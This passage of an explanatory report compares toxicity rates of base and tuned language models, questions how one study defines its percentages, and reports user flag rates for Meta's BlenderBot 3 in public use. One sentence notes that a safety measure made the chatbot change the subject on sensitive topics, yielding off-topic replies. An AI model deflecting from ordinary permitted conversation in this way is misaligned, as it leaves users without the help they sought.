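The tuned model's rate ranges from 1% to 63% depending on the test, a far larger difference than the one between the base and tuned versions in most rows. The third and fourth rows are hard to interpret. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu define their percentage as an average toxicity score, but the base model's 98.8% is higher than its average maximum score of 0.84, and an average cannot exceed the corresponding maximum. The figures look more like the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, which would help explain why they are so high.

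### Rates in real use

All of these prompts came from researchers, who mostly wanted to provoke failures. The best-known rates from ordinary use are for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports feedback on 260,000 of the chatbot's messages from the quarter of participants who gave any. They flagged 0.11% of the messages as inappropriate, 1% as off-topic and 1.36% as nonsensical. Participants thus flagged off-topic replies about nine times as often as offensive ones, roughly 2,600 times compared with 290.

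These are complaint rates, and the true rates are probably higher because users don't flag everything that bothers them. Participants also had to be adults and agree not to deliberately provoke the chatbot. Some of the off-topic replies came from a safety measure that makes BlenderBot 3 try to change the subject when it detects a sensitive topic.

BlenderBot 3 also had further training and safety filters. No comparable rate from public use seems to exist for a base model prompted with a few examples.
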